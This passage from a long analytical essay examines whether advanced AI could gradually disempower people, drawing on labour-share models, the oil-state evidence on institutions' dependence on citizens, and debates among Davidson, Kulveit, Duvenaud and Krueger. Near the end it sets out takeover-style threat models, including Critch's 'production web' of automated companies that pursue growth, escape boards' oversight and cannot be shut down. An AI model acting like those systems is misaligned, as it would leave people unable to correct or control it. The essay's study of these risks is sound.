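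Even before AI can do every task, the labour share can fall without a lasting fall in total wages. The more recent *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic's research institute, models an extreme scenario for 2030 in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. The labour share falls from 60% to 45%, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and output grows by 15% a year. At that rate, the economy grows by a third in about two years, which is enough to return total wages to their earlier level. The scenario illustrates what very fast progress would imply and is not a forecast.

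### How better machines could make people poorer

In the models described so far, total output grows even when wages fall. "Robots Are Us", by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs, presents a model in which output can fall too. The model contains two generations at a time. Young people work, either writing computer code or serving as priests, and save for retirement. Old people spend everything they have and leave nothing to their children, so the savings of the young pay for all the machines and buildings. Firms produce goods using only this physical capital and code.

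If an invention makes code last longer, demand for programmers rises at first, priests retrain as programmers, wages go up, and the young save more. But the old code keeps running, so less new code is needed later. If firms need 100 units of code and 80 survive from the previous generation, the young have to write only 20, instead of the 100 they would write if all of it wore out. They are now competing with code written by programmers who have retired or died, and their wages fall. They save less, the next generation has less capital, and output can end up lower than if nobody had improved the code.

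The result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody leaves anything to the next generation. Kotlikoff defends this by pointing to the public debts and environmental damage older people are passing on, and criticises models in which a single long-lived household automatically shares its gains with its descendants. In practice, families and governments pass on both burdens and gains. A tax that transferred part of the older generation's gains to the young could sustain young people's savings, although Kotlikoff expects the owners of capital to move it abroad to avoid such taxes.

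"Robots Are Us" shows that falling wages can do damage well before machines can do everything, since people in its model still have to write the new code. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in "Immiserizing Automation", find another way automation can do damage before that point. Automating junior jobs makes long careers less attractive, so fewer people become experienced, and output can fall in the long run if the automation saved little money. That problem would disappear if machines could do every task, because they could replace the experienced workers too.

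### Whether people will pay for people

Customers' preference for human priests or musicians could keep labour's share of income above zero even if machines could do the same work. If owners of machines always spend 5% of their income on services that only people can provide, workers receive at least that share, and their wages grow as the economy does.

Restrepo's second conclusion, that the labour share tends to zero, would then be wrong. He avoids this by assuming that enough computing can make up for any lack of a "human touch". He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never gets tired and is always available, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human one. He is probably right about medicine, since few parents would choose a worse treatment for a sick child just because a person provided it. The argument is less convincing for a wedding, a confession or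 a football match, where human participation is part of what people want.

Even if people continue to prefer human performers, they might not keep spending 5% of their income on them. Suppose an owner earns $1 million a year and spends $50,000 of it on live concerts. If her income rises to $100 million and she still spends 5% on concerts, musicians receive $5 million from her. But she may not want a hundred times as much music, and competition from people who have lost other work and want to be musicians holds down the price. If she continues to spend $50,000, the musicians' share of her income falls to 0.05%.

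Chess gives a little evidence in both directions. People still enjoy watching human players, even though IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But only a small number of professionals make a good living from the game. Korinek and Suh find a similar pattern when workers differ in how easily machines can replace them, with a shrinking group of stars earning more and more while most workers lose out.

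Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep rising even when machines could do everything, if a society reserves enough jobs for people, which they call "nostalgic jobs". They also find that slowing automation to protect wages reduces output by a growing fraction, so the temptation to relax the limits on automation would grow every year.

### Why a small share means little influence

High wages and a vanishing labour share can therefore coexist. High wages are good for living standards, but economic influence depends partly on how much other people have. In the first imaginary economy, workers receive 60 of every 100 units of income. If everybody spends 1% of their income on political campaigns, workers spend 0.6 and owners 0.4. In the second economy, workers earn twice as much and spend 1.2, but owners spend 118.8. The same applies to land, newspapers and anything else people must outbid one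 another to buy. Workers who also own machines would have influence, but it would come from owning them rather than from anyone needing their work.

Workers can also exert influence by refusing to work, and this influence falls more abruptly. In Korinek and Suh's illustration, when machines can do 82% of tasks, output falls by 48% if half the workers stop, and to nothing if all of them do. Once machines can do every task, output falls by less than 5% if half stop and by 9% if all do. Restrepo similarly writes that in an AGI economy "we would not be missed." If labour's share of income were 1%, a strike by every worker would reduce total output by 1% and cost the owners of machines nothing.

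A fall in the labour share of income from 60% to 45% would be a larger version of one America has already gone through. The change becomes different in kind when production can continue without people. Until then, even a small group of workers can halt the economy if their task is indispensable. Afterwards, good wages would depend on computing staying expensive, rich customers preferring human work or the law protecting jobs, and workers could not defend any of these by threatening to stop work.

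## Whether institutions serve people because they need them

Stopping work is only one of the threats that people would lose. Governments also need people's taxes, military service, administrative work and obedience. According to the dependence argument, this need is a large part of why institutions treat people tolerably. Earlier machines changed which people a government needed, as when engine drivers became more important and weavers less, but a government that neglected everybody would soon have run short of money and soldiers. If machines could do all the work of an economy and a state, a government could neglect nearly everybody without running short of anything.

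The strongest candidate for a difference of kind between AI and earlier technology is that AI could end institutions' need for people. But the argument also depends on a historical claim, that institutions have served people because they needed them. Institutions might treat people well for other reasons, such as law, habit, affection or conscience, and those reasons might remain after the need is gone.

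### What people have been able to withhold

The best-studied case is taxation. Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist, argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that Europe's rulers built their states largely to pay for war, and that subjects who had the money and men could bargain before handing them over. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, then recalled it in 1640 because he could not otherwise pay for a war against the Scots. Margaret Levi explained in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that even strong rulers bargain because collecting every tax by force is expensive. Governments therefore rely on what she called "quasi-voluntary compliance", in which people pay because they expect the government to keep its promises and their neighbours to pay too, although the law would punish them if they refused.

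The need for taxes also gives a government a reason to invest in people, as Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, emphasise. If schooling costs $C$ per child and raises her lifetime earnings by $\Delta E$, which the government taxes at a rate $t$, then the treasury makes money on schools when

$$t \,\Delta E > C$$

Suppose a child's schooling costs the government $60,000 and raises the child's later earnings by $300,000, which are taxed at 30%. Ignoring interest, the government collects an extra $90,000 in tax, $30,000 more than it spent. If AI reduces the increase in earnings to $50,000, the government collects only $15,000 and loses $45,000. It may still pay for schools, because parents vote or because ministers think children should learn to read. But it would no longer have a financial reason to protect school funding when looking for savings.

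Drago and Laine call the loss of this incentive the "intelligence curse". They add that powerful organisations also look after people because people can threaten those organisations' power by voting or rebelling. A government may care about people for this reason even if it makes no money from them.

Governments also needed people as soldiers, and military service strengthened people's claim to the vote. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 in 1918, after conscripting millions of them. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it could draft 18-year-old men to fight in Vietnam. But people also had to be able to press that claim. The Russian Empire conscripted serfs for terms of up to 25 years and gave them no vote, and Black Americans fought in both world wars while most Southern states kept them from voting.

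Strikes have sometimes forced governments to make concessions. In 1893 a general strike in Belgium pushed parliament into giving every man over 25 a vote, though richer and better-educated men got two or three. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, which may be the last check on a government that has lost everyone else's support, but this works only if the government can't find others to replace them. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on demonstrators mutinied, and the tsar abdicated within days. In Beijing in 1989, the general commanding the 38th Army refused to lead it against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, and the government found other officers who would.

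Automated weapons would give a government as many substitutes for soldiers as it could afford. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems under a government's control do not build their own power bases or defy it out of personal conviction. On this point, gradual disempowerment is more worrying if AI has no goals, because a drone would then have none of the personal goals that may lead a soldier to refuse to shoot his neighbours.

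Duvenaud takes the dependence argument furthest. He told Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical aberration that spread because countries that educated their people and gave them power had stronger economies and armies. He added that governments had to let people move freely so that they could get to work. He expects a government to see such freedoms mainly as a burden once people have no work. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of the population could spend all day campaigning, a state that tolerated as much disruption as it does now would collapse, so it would restrict protest. Wiblin pointed out that people who can bring down a state are not powerless. Duvenaud agreed that their power to disrupt would be the reason for the crackdown. But a government could also keep the peace by paying people, as several oil states have done.

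### Schools before votes

The history of schooling supports the dependence argument but makes it less comforting. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite, studied 109 countries over 200 years in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021). State-controlled primary schooling appeared almost a century before democracy on average. In three-quarters of the countries that became democracies, a large majority of people already had access to primary schooling before the transition. This suggests that people did not generally win schools by voting for them.

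Autocrats often built schools mainly for reasons other than a shortage of skilled workers. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary schooling after civil wars, as Chile did after 1859. She argues that frightened elites wanted schools to teach obedience. These governments depended on their people's obedience, and the people benefited by learning to read. But a government that needs obedience has a reason to choose whatever produces it most cheaply. If surveillance software did so more cheaply than schools, the need for obedience would no longer be a reason to pay for teachers.

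### Governments that live on oil

Oil states come closest to testing the dependence argument, because oil brings in a lot of money but employs few people. Political scientists call a government that relies mainly on such income a rentier state. If governments answer to citizens because they need tax revenue, rentier states should be less accountable to their citizens.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and asked whether its oil and mineral exports, relative to the size of its economy, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for its earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By his estimates, oil lowered the score by 1.5 points in a country as reliant on it as Kuwait or Nigeria,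 where oil exports were worth about 45% of the economy, and the same reliance on other minerals lowered it by 2.1 points. Exports of food and other crops did not lower the score. This fits the dependence argument, since farming needs many workers and most of the income goes to private sellers.

Ross then added possible explanations to his model one at a time. If oil weakens democracy by making taxes unnecessary, for example, its apparent effect should shrink once the model includes taxes.

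| What Ross added to the model | Change in oil's apparent effect |
|---|---|
| Share of revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales | 17% smaller |
| Government spending on goods, services and salaries | 7% smaller |
| Military spending | 6% smaller |
| Size of the armed forces | 7% larger |

By this crude test, taxation explains only about a sixth of oil's effect, though that is more than anything else in the table explains. The influence of taxes also faded when Ross measured it two or three years later instead of one. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist whom Ross quotes, saw little evidence that taxation there had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they spent the money, though heavy taxes had led to revolts that did not bring pressure for democracy.

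Oil countries also differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, and comparisons between them may reflect those differences rather than the effect of oil. A stricter method compares each country only with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that oil had no significant effect when he used this method. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo applied it in 2011 to data going back to 1800 and found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to keep countries from becoming democratic.

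Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed those data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before the late 1970s. As late as 1949, only four countries produced significant amounts of oil, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate, but after 1980 those without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. Lall, who used statistical estimates to fill gaps in the data, also found an effect only after the nationalisations. Researchers still dispute whether that effect holds under other methods.

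If the effect is real, its timing helps to explain it. Countries were already selling oil before the 1970s, but oil reduced governments' need for taxpayers only once governments received the money. By the same reasoning, profits from AI would reduce a government's need for taxpayers only if it could tax or own the companies that earned them. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of it in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil.

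*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines what happens when governments lose oil income. It follows 36 countries from ten years before their oil production peaked to twenty years after. Before the peak, their democracy scores followed the general trend among oil producers. Fifteen years after it, their scores were about 9 points above that trend on a 100-point scale, and about 13 points above it in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell by about 10% of GDP within ten years of the peak, while pro-democracy protests and competitive elections became more common.

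Comparing the same countries over time gives better evidence than comparing Kuwait with Portugal. But a government that loses oil money needs taxpayers more and also has less to spend on patronage and police, and the study cannot separate these causes. The former oil producers also remained much less democratic than countries without oil. Those whose production peaked after 1980 mostly stopped falling further behind these countries.

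### Resource-rich countries that do not fit

Norway was a democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969, and Ross observes that large oil discoveries have had no discernible effect on democracy in rich countries like Norway. Drago and Laine put oil at only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue. The government still needs taxpayers for much of the rest, and employers still need workers. Norway is therefore good evidence that a strong democracy can handle oil money, but it provides little evidence about whether such a democracy could survive if it didn't need its people.

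Botswana is a harder case for the dependence argument. It topped Ross's list of mineral-reliant countries, with exports of diamonds and other minerals worth 35% of its economy. His estimates imply that this should have lowered its democracy score by about 1.6 points out of 10. Yet Botswana has held competitive elections since before its independence in 1966, and in 2024 the party that had governed since independence lost and handed over power.

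In Latin America, oil may even have helped democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their peers, and that its dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Dunning argues that the rich in very unequal countries resist democracy because they expect voters to tax them, and that oil revenue makes such taxes less likely. Large government revenue from AI might likewise make the rich less afraid of being taxed, and so give them less reason to oppose democracy.

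Rentier states also differ greatly in how well their people live. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s and later earned similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person, and neither government relied on its people for most of its money. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

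Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend according to what they think threatens them. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion, so he needed his subjects not to rebel even if he did not need them to produce. AI could weaken this dependence too. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state with advanced AI to predict unrest and stop it early. Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the oil curse because an oil state still needs people to guard the palace and run the ministries, and its oil will eventually run out.

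### Needed but not free

Being needed does not guarantee decent treatment. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, which made the surviving workers more valuable. In England, wages rose despite laws meant to hold them down, and serfdom, which bound peasants to a lord, had nearly disappeared by 1500. But in much of eastern Europe, lords tightened serfdom over the following centuries, and a Russian law code of 1649 tied peasants permanently to their lords' estates.

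The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that a shortage of labour gives landowners a reason to use force. Suppose a peasant produces 10 bushels of grain a week and can live on 4, and it takes 3 bushels a week to stop him running away. His lord can keep the remaining 3. If the peasant can escape to a town that will protect him, stopping him takes 6 bushels, and the lord keeps nothing.

| | Market wage | Lord keeps if he pays the wage | Lord keeps if he uses force |
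|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| After the plague, escape is difficult | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| After the plague, escape is easy | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Before the plague, hiring the peasant costs the lord less than guarding him. Afterwards, the higher wage makes force worthwhile, unless the peasant can easily escape. In this example, being needed more makes some peasants worse off.

Domar recognised that his hypothesis did not explain why western Europe's lords failed to restore serfdom after the plague. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that western peasants were better organised, with long-established village communities that could resist a lord together. Many eastern villages had begun as settlements directed by a lord and were weaker. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), by Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, models two opposing effects of labour scarcity, either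 of which can be stronger. Scarcity makes a worker's effort more valuable, which encourages employers to use force, but it also improves the worker's alternatives, which discourages force.

The same distinction exists within some countries today. Foreigners make up more than nine-tenths of Qatar's workforce, and its economy would stop without them. But they cannot vote, an employer can easily replace any one of them from abroad, and sponsorship rules long prevented many from changing jobs without permission. They would have great power if they all stopped work together, but they rarely can. Qatari citizens, whose labour the economy needs much less, have high incomes and generous public services.

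People therefore benefit from being needed only if they can withhold what others need from them, by leaving, organising or refusing. This weakens the argument that institutions treat people well because they need them, but it also implies that AI could weaken people's position before it makes them unnecessary. An employer who can replace a worker with software within a day does not have to give her much, even if he prefers to keep her. Employers have often used the threat of replacement by other workers in the same way, so this part of the decline in people's bargaining power would differ from earlier changes in degree.

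### Supported but not needed

In a typical rich country, roughly half the population has no paid job. Most are children, students, pensioners, full-time carers or people too ill or disabled to work, and most live tolerably. This would be hard to explain if institutions supported only the people they needed.

Some government support for people without paid jobs fits the argument that institutions serve people because they need them. Children will work later, and carers do unpaid work. Pensioners have already worked, vote in large numbers, and have the support of workers who expect to draw pensions themselves. People with severe lifelong disabilities are a clearer test, because many will never have a job and no government fears a revolt by them.

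A defender of the argument can reply that these people have relatives and fellow citizens whom institutions do need. A nurse who votes to support her disabled brother has influence partly because the state needs nurses and taxpayers. The Nazi killing of disabled people gives this reply some support, because the victims had almost nothing to withhold from the state and whatever protection they had came from people who did. In 1940 and 1941, the regime gassed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people, after years of propaganda that depicted them as a burden on productive citizens. Hitler halted the gassings in August 1941, after protests by relatives and clergy, at a time when he needed public support for the war. Historians disagree about how much the protests mattered, and doctors and nurses went on killing patients less visibly, by starvation and drugs, until 1945.

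The reply explains how support for people who are not needed can prevail, but not why anyone wants to give it. Institutions' dependence on people may give conscience its political force without being its source. The nurse supports her brother because she loves him, and she would still love him if a machine took her job.

Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how much people receive out of goodwill when they have little power over the giver. Poor people abroad cannot vote in rich countries, pay little tax there and seldom threaten their governments. In 2023, the main donor countries gave about 0.37% of their national income in official aid, some of it for strategic reasons. OECD countries spend about a fifth of their national income on social programmes at home, more than fifty times as much. The comparison exaggerates the importance of being needed, because people contribute to their own pensions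 and feel closer to their compatriots. But it suggests that people receive much less support when it depends on goodwill alone.

Even weak goodwill might provide enough to live on in a much richer economy. If AI made the world economy a hundred times as large, 0.37% of its output would equal 37% of today's world output. That could prevent absolute disempowerment unless land and energy became extremely expensive, but people would still be relatively disempowered because they would depend on whoever made the payments. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government distributing the profits of AI would gain economic leverage over its citizens while they lost their economic leverage over the government.

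Duvenaud expects goodwill between citizens to weaken as well. When people live by producing things, one person can succeed without making another worse off. But if everyone lives on a fixed public payment, a larger share for one group means less for the rest, so people have a reason to argue that others deserve less. He accepts that they might also campaign together for larger payments, and pensioners and workers already do both, sometimes in the same election.

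Pensioners and disabled people show that a society can support many people it does not need. They provide little evidence about a society that needs hardly anyone, because every existing welfare system depends on a large workforce.

### Whether any society has done without its people

Institutions in every past society have needed people to some degree. Even the richest oil state needs soldiers, engineers and clerks, though it may hire them from abroad. The closest precedents for a population that institutions don't need are groups whose land a stronger society wanted more than their labour.

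The Cherokee in the American South had farms, a newspaper and a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory. But Georgia's settlers wanted the land, and in 1838 federal troops began to force the Cherokee west. By a common estimate, about 4,000 of some 16,000 died. On nearby plantations, owners held Black people in slavery for their labour. The contrast fits the idea that people can be kept in place because others need them, yet not be free, although racism and war shaped both outcomes. It also shows that legal rights can fail when nobody with power depends on the people who hold them.

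Native Americans later regained some of their rights, although the economy had not come to depend on their labour. Congress made all Native Americans born in the United States citizens in 1924, and courts began to enforce more of their treaties in the later twentieth century. Political organisation and changing moral views can therefore improve the position of people whom a government does not need. But these gains took generations, and Native Americans were appealing to a society whose members still had influence over their government.

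Nobody can calculate from such cases how much of people's decent treatment comes from being needed, but the oil studies allow a narrower estimate. Oil mainly reduces a government's dependence on taxpayers. In Ross's figures, the heaviest reliance on oil is associated with a loss of about 15% of the democracy scale, and countries regained roughly 9% to 13% of a similar scale after their production began to fall. If both results are causal, this one form of dependence accounts for perhaps a tenth or slightly more of the distance between the least and most democratic governments. Losing every form of dependence at once could do much more damage, because a ruler who doesn't need taxpayers but does need soldiers still has to consider what the soldiers will accept. The damage might be smaller where other protections are as strong as Norway's.

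A gradual fall in the need for people would differ from earlier changes only in degree, and much of it would resemble what weavers, peasants and the subjects of oil states have already experienced. It becomes different in kind when a government can pay its bills, put down a revolt and carry out its orders without the cooperation of any large group of people. Past governments risked bankruptcy, mutiny or collapse if they mistreated everyone at once, but such a government would not. People might still have votes and shares in the companies that own the machines, but enforcing election results and court rulings has so far depended on officials and soldiers from the same population.

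## Who gains the influence that people lose

Even if a government no longer needed its people, somebody would presumably still own the machines and give the orders. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, argues on this basis in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end in power concentration. If AI has no goals, only power concentration seems to be left, and a sceptic can call that inequality.

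Davidson argues that if nobody earns wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and can have AI invest it for them. Because they have the money, they also decide which films, news and ideas find buyers. In politics, he expects a few countries and companies to dominate. He doesn't see why the dozens of people running them would compete so fiercely that they lost control, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them. He accepts that everyone could lose influence even if AI did what people intended, but he guesses, in notes he calls very rough, that this is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

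Another critic of the original paper argued that handing decisions to AI is harmless in itself, and that what matters is who gets to spend the profits. Suppose software runs a shipping line and the owner hasn't read a contract in years. She still has influence if she can withdraw $100 million and spend it on an election campaign.

### Whether power concentration is only inequality

Davidson's dilemma supports less of the reduction claim than it seems to, because he concludes that gradual disempowerment is not a separate danger but still regards extreme power concentration as a grave one. A few permanent rulers could waste most of humanity's potential or share its benefits generously, depending on what they wanted.

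This inequality would also differ from the familiar kind. In *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, Cordelli (2026) lists the main moral criticisms of capitalism: it distributes wealth unjustly, owners exploit workers, and owners control the labour of people whose survival depends on working for them. Only the first criticism would apply unchanged to owners who had no use for workers.

Inequality might also last much longer with AI. In the past, new fortunes have often overtaken old ones, but Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that AI could prevent this. If AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can get rich by working. If everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns the same return. Savings of $10,000 and $10 million might both grow a hundredfold, but the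 richer saver would still have a thousand times as much.

### Whether the people at the top would be in charge

Kulveit, Duvenaud and Krueger all replied to Davidson online. Kulveit distinguished two meanings of "aligned". He thinks everyone could still lose influence if it means that AI does roughly what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He accepts Davidson's dilemma only if it means something far more demanding, such as carrying out what humanity would want after careful reflection. Davidson replied that even with the weaker kind of alignment, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

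The distinction matters for the agentless version, because software without goals cannot seek power but can still fail its users. A news app trained to hold attention, for example, may leave a reader worse informed every year. Davidson finds the version with somewhat misaligned AI that does not seek power distinct and interesting.

Kulveit also argued that people at the top often have less power than their titles imply. Medieval English kings had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs now collects these duties, but the king has little say in what it collects or how the government uses the money. Kulveit expects AI in a ministry to serve the ministry rather than its nominal head, with people merely approving what the AI proposes. If the AI instead served a particular person, such as the American president, a republic would become a personal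 dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

Davidson asked why the people in office would not foresee this and change the software, and why AI that served the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. The customs example shows that a title can outlast its power, but the king's power over taxes passed to ministers and Parliament, who can still change the rates. Influence would have passed to nobody only if ministers and Parliament could not change the rates either.

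Kulveit's reply about culture is harder to fit into the dilemma. Davidson assumes that rich people will shape culture through what they buy, but culture also shapes what they want. Kulveit gives the example of anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, which he says influence right-wing debate in America and even what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that people would own the AI that produced culture, and that ideas which harm their believers tend to reduce the believers' power. Duvenaud replied that the owners might be shareholders in companies competing to make the most clickable posts. An owner could then keep his influence while his preferences changed in ways that neither he nor the shareholders had chosen.

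### Whether rivals could agree to hold back

Krueger expects competition to push even powerful people into giving up control. Someone might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI system run his domain afterwards, and rivals would have to accept similar terms to keep up. Davidson objected that this requires misaligned AI, because with aligned AI the person could leave his domain to a system that represented him. Krueger disagreed, saying that people facing hard trade-offs often choose selfish, short-term goals. If the AI has no goals, the domain would pass to software that follows instructions. For people to lose control that way, the owner would have to care too little about what happened after his death to write good instructions.

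Davidson thinks a few leaders could avoid this outcome because they would deal with one another repeatedly. The table gives invented payoffs for one of two companies, each deciding whether to hold back or race ahead.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 |

If they choose only once, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both get 1 when they could have had 3. If they choose every year, each can threaten to race forever after the first betrayal. Let $\delta$ be how much a company values next year's payoff relative to this year's. Holding back is then worthwhile if

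$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \quad\text{so}\quad \delta \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

Cooperation can therefore last if both companies value next year at least half as much as this year. But the threat fails if one year of racing is enough to put a rival out of business for good.

Krueger added that rivals who would all gain from an agreement may not agree on how to divide the gains. If the company in the lead insists on 70% and the other on half, they get nothing, and they have no principle for deciding who should give way. This is a good reason to expect rivals to race even when they would all prefer not to. However, if one company beats another, the winner's owners gain influence. To show that everybody loses influence, Krueger needs to show that racing favours companies that no person controls.

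Defenders of the gradual disempowerment thesis sometimes argue that a company that asks its AI only for growth will beat one that also insists on keeping people in charge. Critics reply that the second company does not have to slow down for people to approve each decision. Its AI can pursue growth just as hard while people keep the right to decide how the wealth is eventually used. Keeping that right might cost very little if the software works as intended, but it would cost more if somebody had to keep checking the software. Krueger expects safety to be so expensive that competition will stop companies from paying for it.

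### Ownership and votes as safeguards

Most people would not be among the few who run the leading companies, so their position would depend on what they owned and how they could vote. Duvenaud pointed out that, when he wrote, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, so they could not protect themselves simply by owning a share of everything. Another participant answered that the same rules would bar AI systems at least as strictly. Davidson concluded that the rules would therefore concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest. If AI has no goals, those people are the only ones who could gain.

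The value of property also depends on the state's willingness to enforce property rights. *Property and Political Power* (Claassen, 2021) reports the political scientist Jeffrey Winters's view that the very rich in democracies rely on an impersonal bureaucratic state to defend their property, rather than defending it themselves. Kulveit made a similar point about everyone's savings. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now, when property already depends on the state. Duvenaud answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

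Davidson suggests that the state tax AI, give everyone money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns, so that they rely less on yearly government payments. A stake of $600,000 earning 5% a year would pay its owner $30,000 a year indefinitely. The state could still confiscate everyone's stake, but that would be more conspicuous than letting a benefit fall behind prices. The scheme would protect people's income better than their influence. Claassen argues that property gives its owner political power only if she can decide how to invest it. If a citizen could neither direct her fund's investments nor vote its shares, she would be comfortable, but the fund's managers would have the power.

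Votes protect people differently from property. Somebody with 1% of the world's wealth can keep roughly that share by investing well, whatever the other owners do, but a party with 1% of the votes may get nothing it wants. A majority without property, however, can vote itself an income. The two safeguards are stronger together, since voters can protect property and owners can pay for campaigns and lawsuits, but both work only if somebody enforces them.

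### Aristocrats and kings

In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Beren Millidge, like Duvenaud, compares human owners in an AI economy to the landed aristocrats. He tries to explain why the aristocrats declined even though they owned most of the capital at a time when factories and canals needed huge investments.

Several of Millidge's explanations do not require the newcomers to be machines. Industrialisation created new kinds of capital, and owning farmland did not help aristocrats predict which factories would succeed. They also could not easily buy a share of everything, because much of the growth came from new businesses that started with a small loan and expanded out of their own profits. Even investors who chose well often had little control over the managers, who knew far more about the business.

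Millidge also argues that newcomers dilute the old owners' share. If newcomers capture a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the economy in each economic generation, the original owners' share after $n$ generations is

$$s_n = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

when they began with everything. If newcomers capture 1% each time, the old owners lose half their share in 69 generations. If newcomers capture half, the old owners have less than 1% after seven. Millidge thinks AI systems would be the newcomers, but that requires them to hold capital for themselves. If AI has no goals, somebody else owns what each system earns, and dilution replaces some rich people with others. It would even undo the frozen inequality that Alexander describes. Which of the two happens depends on whether everyone can invest in the new businesses on equal terms.

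Readers also disagreed about the history. One objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that kept their titles and leaves out the French royal house and the Qing dynasty. Still, the objection shows that people can lose political dominance and keep a comfortable life. Another reader argued that aristocrats whose AI served them faithfully would have been in a different position, as if a fixed share of all industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them. This is a good reply to Millidge's point about managers, since software with no goals would have no private reason to cheat its employer, but it doesn't address the case of an owner who gives the software bad instructions.

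The decline of kings seems closer to a gradual loss of influence. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since Queen Anne in 1708, although the legal power still exists. But a commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that kings lost much of their power through violence. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, a revolution overthrew James II, and the French executed Louis XVI. The commenter argued that later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they knew what might happen otherwise, and thought this looked more like AI taking over a few countries by force and the rest surrendering.

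Another commenter added that medieval kings had been useful to the nobles for settling disputes, and that this justification disappeared as kings gained more real power. Persuasion may also have mattered, since the court read witty critics of monarchy such as Voltaire. In all these explanations, however, somebody else wanted the king's power or benefited from its loss. Like the aristocrats, the kings lost their influence to other people, so they are not a precedent for influence disappearing altogether.

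### Companies that trade mainly with one another

For nobody to gain, the economy would have to stop serving its owners as well as its workers. Scott Alexander imagined such an economy in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), starting with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers are supporting families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to take her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If every company changed in the same way, the economy could build mines, railways and robots very quickly without any of it being for anyone's benefit.

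Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023) describes a similar "production web" to illustrate harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. In the story, companies adopt software that helps managers and later replaces them. Companies that keep human workers fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing begin to supply one another with everything they need. At first people benefit from cheap goods, and many who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Later, board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people rely on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down without terrible hardship. The companies go on using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

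Critch's earlier post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), tells the story with events in different orders. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers in another, but the ending is the same. He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant, who will probably arrive even if the leader changes or someone wanders off. He attributes the ending to competitive pressure to produce, which he deliberately does not treat as an agent.

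The production web is still not quite a story without agents, because in the 2023 version the software has learned to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status by copying human business leaders. Readers of the earlier post asked why a company would pursue production for its own sake if its software served the shareholders. Critch answered that boards would let automated executives act too quickly to consult them, because rivals were doing the same. This explains how shareholders could lose track of a company, but they could still ask for dividends.

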